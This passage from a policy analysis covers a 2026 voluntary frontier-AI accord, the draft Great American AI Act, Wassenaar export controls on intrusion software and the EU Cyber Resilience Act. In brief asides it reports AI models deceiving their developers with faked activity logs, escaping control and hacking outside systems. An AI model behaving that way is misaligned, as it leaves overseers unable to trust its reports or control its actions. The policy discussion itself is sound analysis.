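The accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks its word. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally pursue a company for deceiving consumers. SB 53's ban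 on false statements about catastrophic risk may fill a little of this gap. Under that law, a signatory could be sued for falsely claiming that outsiders had checked its controls, but probably not for doing nothing and keeping quiet about it.

The signatories disagreed with the administration about whether the document was only a first step. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as "mission accomplished" (Basu's phrase). On legislation, the text goes no further than "it may make sense to codify these steps", whereas the companies that made promises in 2023 had expected regulation to replace them.

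### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress already had a draft bill that would have written something similar into law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other members, two from each party, joined them.

| | Joint Commitment | Draft act |
| --- | --- | --- |
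| Who is covered | Six signatories | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million; main duties above $500 million |
| Outside check | Independent auditor or evaluator | Federally licensed verifier, within a year and then every six months |
| What the outsider judges | Whether controls operate as intended | Compliance, and whether the precautions are adequate |
| Incident reports to government | None mentioned | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
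| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders |
| Who revises it | The companies, at regular meetings | Commerce Department, within limits set by Congress |

Most of the draft's vocabulary comes from the states. It uses California's frontier AI framework, its 10^26 threshold, its $500 million test for large developers and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the sponsors made four changes to these definitions, and the changes have opposing effects.

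The $50 million floor makes the draft looser than California's law. A startup that trains a frontier model but sells nothing must report critical safety incidents in California, but it would not count as a frontier developer under the draft. The sponsors also left out the states' requirement that the harm come from a "single incident", so the definition could more easily cover many small thefts by one model.

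The larger change is that the draft covers incidents even if no one was harmed. The state reporting systems required harm, which kept out stolen weights and escaped models. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable as a loss of control. But the sponsors dropped the category for models that deceive their developers, so the faked activity logs in that case would not have been reportable on their own. It's hard to see why a drafter who wanted near misses reported would leave that category out.

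### Verifiers with a licence

Illinois requires an auditor to check whether a company followed its own framework, and the federal draft would also have the auditor judge whether that framework is adequate. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes independent verification organisations, licensed by CAISI, that would assess whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An Illinois auditor could pass a company that tested only a model trained to refuse harmful requests, but a competent verifier applying the draft's standard ought to fail it.

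Developers would have to show verifiers unredacted material. CAISI's director could order an extra audit after an incident or a substantial change to a model, and verifiers might have to correct an earlier report if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities. CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence for using obsolete methods, which is a way to keep the tests current without writing them into the statute.

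The draft's effect depends on what "acceptable" means. The draft lists the term among those it defines, but a definition can't make up for the lack of a scientific way to measure risk, and companies still disagree about how to estimate risk from test results. CAISI would need staff who can tell good assessments from bad ones. The sponsors propose giving it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and letting it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

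Verifiers would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This would help create a market for verification, since few small research groups could risk a lawsuit over a catastrophe. But the main penalty for careless work would then be losing a licence, and CAISI might hesitate to revoke licences at first because there would be few other verifiers to choose from.

The fines are modest for companies of this size. A violation that continued for a year would cost at most $365 million, about 0.03% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking funds, according to Basu. Federal and state attorneys general could seek court orders, which would worry a developer more.

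### The state laws it would displace

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. According to CSIS, the administration again asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would preempt state laws in its March 2026 recommendations.

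The draft's version is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and sell AI, and ordinary lawsuits could continue. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act most.

Even for those three, the boundary is unclear. A duty to keep weights secure during training is about development, but a duty to publish a report on the day of release looks more like deployment regulation, and a state could argue that the act leaves it in force. The act could also delay the first audits. If it took effect on 1 July 2027, it would probably stop Illinois from requiring its first audits in January 2028, while the first federal audits might not come until July 2028. CAISI would have the twelve months after the act took effect to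 write the licensing rules and approve enough verifiers. The state laws could return in July 2030, and the sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date for the federal duties, so companies might then face both.

The sponsors released the text to gather comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft has not become law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI that thought the draft did too little to address the problem. At the end of September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse. Speaker Mike Johnson said then that technology had made the House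 AI task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### What technical staff can do

Voluntary testing gives engineers some freedom that a statute can easily take away. A government specialist with a security clearance can tell a company that its model's answer about a weapon is correct, without either having to publish the reason. An engineer can share a puzzling result before anyone knows what it means. If a test is flawed, the company and the government can replace it the following week. Once a report can lead to a fine, lawyers will want to read it first, as participants in the EU drafting process warned.

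The arrangement works less well for an engineer whose managers don't want to hear the result. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such an engineer could go to the internal team, and perhaps through it to the board's committee. If the directors sided with the executives, the accord would offer no further step. A whistleblower statute that protects reports of legal violations may not help either, because breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal.

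Under the draft, a company that failed to follow its published framework would violate federal law. Employees and independent contractors could report the violation, and an employee punished for reporting would be entitled to reinstatement and twice the lost pay, with interest. Covering contractors is an improvement on SB 53, which leaves them out. But California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and the draft does not. If the draft preempted state whistleblower rules, which is uncertain, staff would lose that channel. Someone who thought a test was rushed would also need to identify a promise in the framework that the company had broken by rushing it.

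### Whether to enact the promises

The administration's case for voluntary practice is partly about competence. Trump said models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The speed of change is also a serious argument for voluntary practice. The House task force finished its report in December 2024, and less than two years later the Speaker called its ideas obsolete. A statute written at the same time might have become outdated as quickly. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions open.

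This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to leave out duties to test models, report incidents or refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, since those duties don't go out of date when models improve. The draft mostly reflects this difference. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, and a separate part would set up voluntary model testing alongside the compulsory audits, so the informal exchange between engineers could continue.

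Supporters of legislation can also point to how easily voluntary arrangements end. Biden's order disappeared in a day, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. A law would also cover developers that never signed anything, and careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage because their rivals would have to meet the same requirements. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants liability and regulation to change the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. Legislation could also make rules more predictable for companies. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that without a clear statute, both governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems. The June directive, which suddenly restricted who could use a model, is an example of that uncertainty.

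Some of the pressure for restraint comes from the leading companies. Anthropic supported the laws in California and Illinois, and Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. Duball reports that after the White House meeting, Amodei said ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. A rival could suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves.

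The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees can satisfy auditors more easily than one that has just reached the frontier, and a leading company gains from any rule that makes it harder for others to overtake it. But a slowdown at the frontier would hurt the leaders most, including Anthropic, and a revenue threshold like the draft's can exempt smaller firms. The accord that Sacks welcomed has much the same problem, since six companies meet to write the safety standards for their own industry and no official can overrule them.

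## Software security: vulnerability disclosure, export controls and the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments regulated hacking tools and insecure software before they turned to frontier AI. People who work on software complained that definitions in an export control agreed in 2013 and an EU law proposed in 2022 covered their ordinary work. Negotiators and legislators later changed both texts, so the original and revised wording can be compared.

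### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner doesn't want. Publishing the flaw at once would alert attackers as well as users, and keeping quiet would leave it for someone else to find. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, and the maker releases a fix before the details become public.

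Suppose a student discovers that a home router accepts any password longer than 200 characters. She sends the maker a short program that demonstrates the flaw, known as a proof of concept. The engineers run it, fix the software and release an update, and she publishes her findings a month later. She could instead report the flaw through a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), anonymously if she prefers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) also encourages makers of widely used products to pay for such reports, because the same information can sell for a high price on the black market.

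Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works only if whoever finds a flaw can send technical details to the software's maker, often in another country, and few other people know about the flaw until the update is ready. Export controls can make it harder to send those details, and mandatory reports to governments can make it harder to keep the flaw secret.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

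The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 of them in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies whose export they will control. A company needs a government licence to export anything on the lists. The arrangement can't bind its members, who apply the lists through their own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the control on intrusion software to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western products. Britain and France negotiated its addition to the lists in 2013.

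By the members' definition, intrusion software was software that someone had built or altered to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to do one of two things:

- extract data from a device, or modify data on it;
- change the normal execution path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

Members controlled exports of products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, which covered the surveillance toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. They also controlled exports of the technology needed to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself.

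This definition describes what software does, and a researcher's proof of concept does much the same things as spyware. Suppose a researcher shows that a malicious web page can break out of a browser's sandbox and start another program. Her demonstration meets the definition because it defeats a countermeasure and runs instructions from outside. Her notes on how to build it are technology for developing intrusion software. She differs from a spyware company in her purpose and in whose computers she attacks, but neither is part of the definition.

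A commentary in Just Security warned that countries would struggle to write rules that covered spyware like FinFisher but left out vulnerability information and automatic updaters. (An updater also changes how a program on someone's computer runs.)

### The American proposal of 2015

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which set out how the Commerce Department would apply the control, proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The control would cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points. Officials would by default refuse a licence for anything that supported attacks on zero-day flaws, which have no fix yet. According to Hinck, a researcher might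 even have needed a licence to share an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, with a foreign national.

American export rules do not apply to technology that is already public. Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product could therefore have published the details without a licence, but might have needed one to tell the company privately, which is safer.

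The bureau received almost 300 comments. Its later account in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), groups the complaints into three: the control was too broad and technically inaccurate, it put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and its rules on technology could cripple security research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that products that protect computers could meet the definition, because they also hook into a system and modify its code.

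The bureau asked for comments because it did not know what impact the rule would have, although US law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual consultation. One of its questions was whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

### What the 2017 exemptions changed

Commerce officials could have softened their own rule, but much of the trouble came from wording in the international list. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. That December the other members refused to accept even narrower language, although the American delegation had brought in technical experts from the security industry. The following spring, the software trade association BSA (2017) and an industry coalition asked the members to rescope the controls "so that they reach only their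 intended targets".

In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes, which appear as new notes and definitions in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) and in the American account of the negotiations:

- The control on products now covers those designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software. The old wording covered any product designed to operate or communicate with it.
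- The control on technology no longer applies to exchanges for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Software limited to providing basic updates is exempt.

The researcher in Texas could now write to the German company without a licence. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had advised the American delegation, called the progress "substantial and important" in The Hill. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) also welcomed the result. It said its main concerns had been disclosure and the sharing of tools that criminals use to control botnets (networks of infected computers), and that louder complaints had overshadowed both.

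The changes did not give practitioners a better definition of intrusion software. Hinck thought it unclear whether the changes helped makers of legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response. The exemption for those activities covers only what export law calls technology, which is mostly know-how, so a finished tool may still need a licence.

The American rule of October 2021 dealt with part of this problem through a new licence exception. A company can export security tools to most destinations without applying for a licence, unless it has reason to know that someone will use them on a system without the owner's authorisation. The American test therefore includes permission, which was missing from the 2013 definition. Sales to many foreign governments, and to private buyers in some countries, remain restricted.

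That rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The delay hindered efforts to stop American companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, although many of the products already needed licences because they contained encryption. The EU had put intrusion software on its control list in 2015, so researchers there had to work under the broad wording in the meantime.

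### When open-source software counts as commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to build their products to the act's security requirements and repair flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Companies can hire people to do this, but commercial products also contain a great deal of open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, and volunteers write some of it.

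Recital 10 of the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) said that the law should not cover open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". However, it described commercial activity broadly. Charging for technical support could count, and so could running a platform through which the maker earned money from other services.

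OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software*, a submission backed by the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, welcomed the intent but asked for fixes to three problems with the exemption. The Open Source Initiative's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous* recognised the attempt at an exemption but warned that the law might still harm open source. *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the French free-software association April, objected that the exemption was in a recital, which helps people interpret a law but creates no rule of its own, and that it was so narrow that code published on GitHub could fall under the law merely because GitHub also sells services.

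The Internet Society's *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) gave the example of distributing FreeBSD, a free operating system, and suggested that such software might count as a critical product and therefore need an external assessment. The digital rights network EDRi wanted an exemption for not-for-profit projects and those run by very small businesses.

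GitHub (2023) proposed replacement wording that would have treated charging for the product itself or for update subscriptions as a sign of a commercial product. The wording would also have stated that technical support, consulting and sponsorship were outside the law's scope. GitHub also asked legislators to move the exemption into Article 2, where it would be binding.

Legislators had rewritten the passage by December 2023. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reproduces a draft of 20 December in which paid support no longer counted as commercial activity if it only recovered costs. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, which develops open-source internet software, had criticised the proposal. That month he wrote in a note added to *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* that his concerns "have been heard".

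| | Recital 10 of the 2022 proposal | 2024 regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid technical support | May be commercial | May be commercial if the price does more than recover costs |
| Donations | Not mentioned | May be commercial if they exceed costs, but not without an intention to make a profit |
| Components for other makers' products | Not mentioned | Covered only if the original maker earns money from the component |
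| Non-profit developers | Not mentioned | Not commercial if all earnings after costs serve non-profit aims |
| People who contribute code to a project they don't run | Not mentioned | Not covered |

Suppose two volunteers maintain a program for compressing images and charge €20,000 a year for support, which just covers their costs. The support fee could have made the project commercial and the volunteers manufacturers under the proposal, but it does not under the final text. A phone company that builds their program into its phones must check that the program is secure, tell the volunteers about any flaw it finds, and share any fix it has written. Good engineers already reported flaws and shared fixes as a courtesy before the law required it.

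GitHub did not get the exemption it wanted in Article 2. The articles limit the law to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but the recitals still contain most of the explanation of what that means. Profitable support can still count as commercial activity. A company that sells open-source software has the same duties as any other manufacturer, which is reasonable, since its customers face the same risks whether or not they can read the code.

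### The open-source software steward

Foundations were harder to classify. A foundation may sell nothing yet host and manage code that thousands of commercial products use. Treating it as a manufacturer would make it responsible for products it doesn't sell, while exempting it completely would leave nobody responsible for how the project handles its flaws.

The legislators created a new category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. It can be a company or a foundation. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in developing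 the product, and severe incidents if they affect the systems it provides for development. Authorities can't fine a steward for any breach.

The open source steward category preserves a distinction that engineers would recognise, between maintaining shared code and selling a product. But a year after the law's adoption, Rybczynska (2025) reported in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that there were still many questions about what stewards had to do. Their duties begin on 11 December 2027.

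### From voluntary disclosure to compulsory reports

The Cyber Resilience Act makes parts of coordinated disclosure compulsory. Every manufacturer must have a policy for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. It must also tell the authorities about any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing from this requirement, though anyone may report them voluntarily.

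Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. An incident can be severe because of what it could cause, such as malicious code reaching users through a company's updates. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires developers to report most AI incidents only after someone has been hurt.

| Counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware, unless stated | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
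| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

These duties began on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting website the same day. The manufacturer sends one notification to the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its security decisions, and that team forwards it to teams in the other member states where the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy immediately. Companies cannot submit reports automatically in the first version of the site. The site will accept voluntary reports, including those on near misses, only in a later phase.

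### Sending unrepaired flaws to governments

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may have to report a flaw long before a fix is ready. Security specialists objected to this while the law was being negotiated. An unrepaired flaw in a popular phone is useful to an intelligence agency, and a collection of such flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. Coordinated disclosure is meant to limit how many offices know about a flaw, because each one could leak it.

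The objection is weaker for flaws that someone is already exploiting, because at least one attacker knows about them and a warning helps the national teams look for victims. But a flaw that one group has used against a few targets can do far more damage once many criminal groups have it.

The final text contains several protections. Until a fix exists, the manufacturer has to give only general information about the product, the flaw and how attackers are using it. The final report must describe the vulnerability and its severity. The manufacturer can mark information as sensitive, and the CSIRT that first receives the information can delay forwarding it on security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In rarer cases, such as when spreading the information would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only an outline. A separate legal act sets the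 conditions for delay. The European Commission adopted it in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

These protections limit how widely the information is shared, but do not let a company withhold it until the flaw is fixed. The first CSIRT still gets the early warning within 24 hours, and that team, rather than the manufacturer, decides whether to delay sharing it with others. A skilled attacker can learn where to look from even a general description. The articles on reporting also do not forbid a government from using a reported flaw for its own spying, so the objection about intelligence agencies remains largely unanswered.

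Reports also reach authorities that can penalise the manufacturer. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that the CSIRTs share some of the information with the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the act. Under the act, reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a company's liability, but the flaw could still reveal a breach. Independent researchers received less protection than companies. In some member states they can be prosecuted for looking for vulnerabilities, and the act only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against such prosecutions.

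### Why some objections succeeded

Practitioners did best when they could name an activity that a definition covered by mistake. Critics fairly described the intrusion software control as "too broad", but negotiators couldn't tell from that which words to change, and the definition is still broad. The complaint that a researcher would need a licence to report a flaw identified one harmful result, which an exemption could remove without also exempting spyware companies. The Americans failed in 2016, after announcing that they wanted the controls removed, and succeeded in 2017 with specific exemptions. This suggests that specific requests worked better but doesn't prove it, since the other members had also had another year to consider the issue.

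Proposing replacement wording probably also helped, because it gave legislators something to work from. The final Cyber Resilience Act moves towards GitHub's proposal on support and sponsorship, but it doesn't go as far on support and it adds rules that the proposal did not contain. Several organisations were asking for similar changes, so the resemblance doesn't show whose text legislators used.

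Both episodes also left time for revision. The Wassenaar members reconsider their lists every year, and the United States held its consultation before the rule could take effect. The EU's legislators spent fifteen months on the proposal before the December 2023 draft, and the law's first reporting duties began almost two years after its adoption. The EU's AI code also went through successive drafts that were open for comment, though over a much shorter period.

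The practitioners also had powerful allies. Security companies, independent researchers, digital rights groups and members of Congress from both parties opposed the 2015 rule, and large software companies wanted a clear exemption for the open-source code they depend on. This makes it hard to separate the effect of technical advice from that of ordinary lobbying. The authorities wanted information about unrepaired flaws for themselves. The practitioners obtained limits on who sees the reports but could not stop governments from requiring them.
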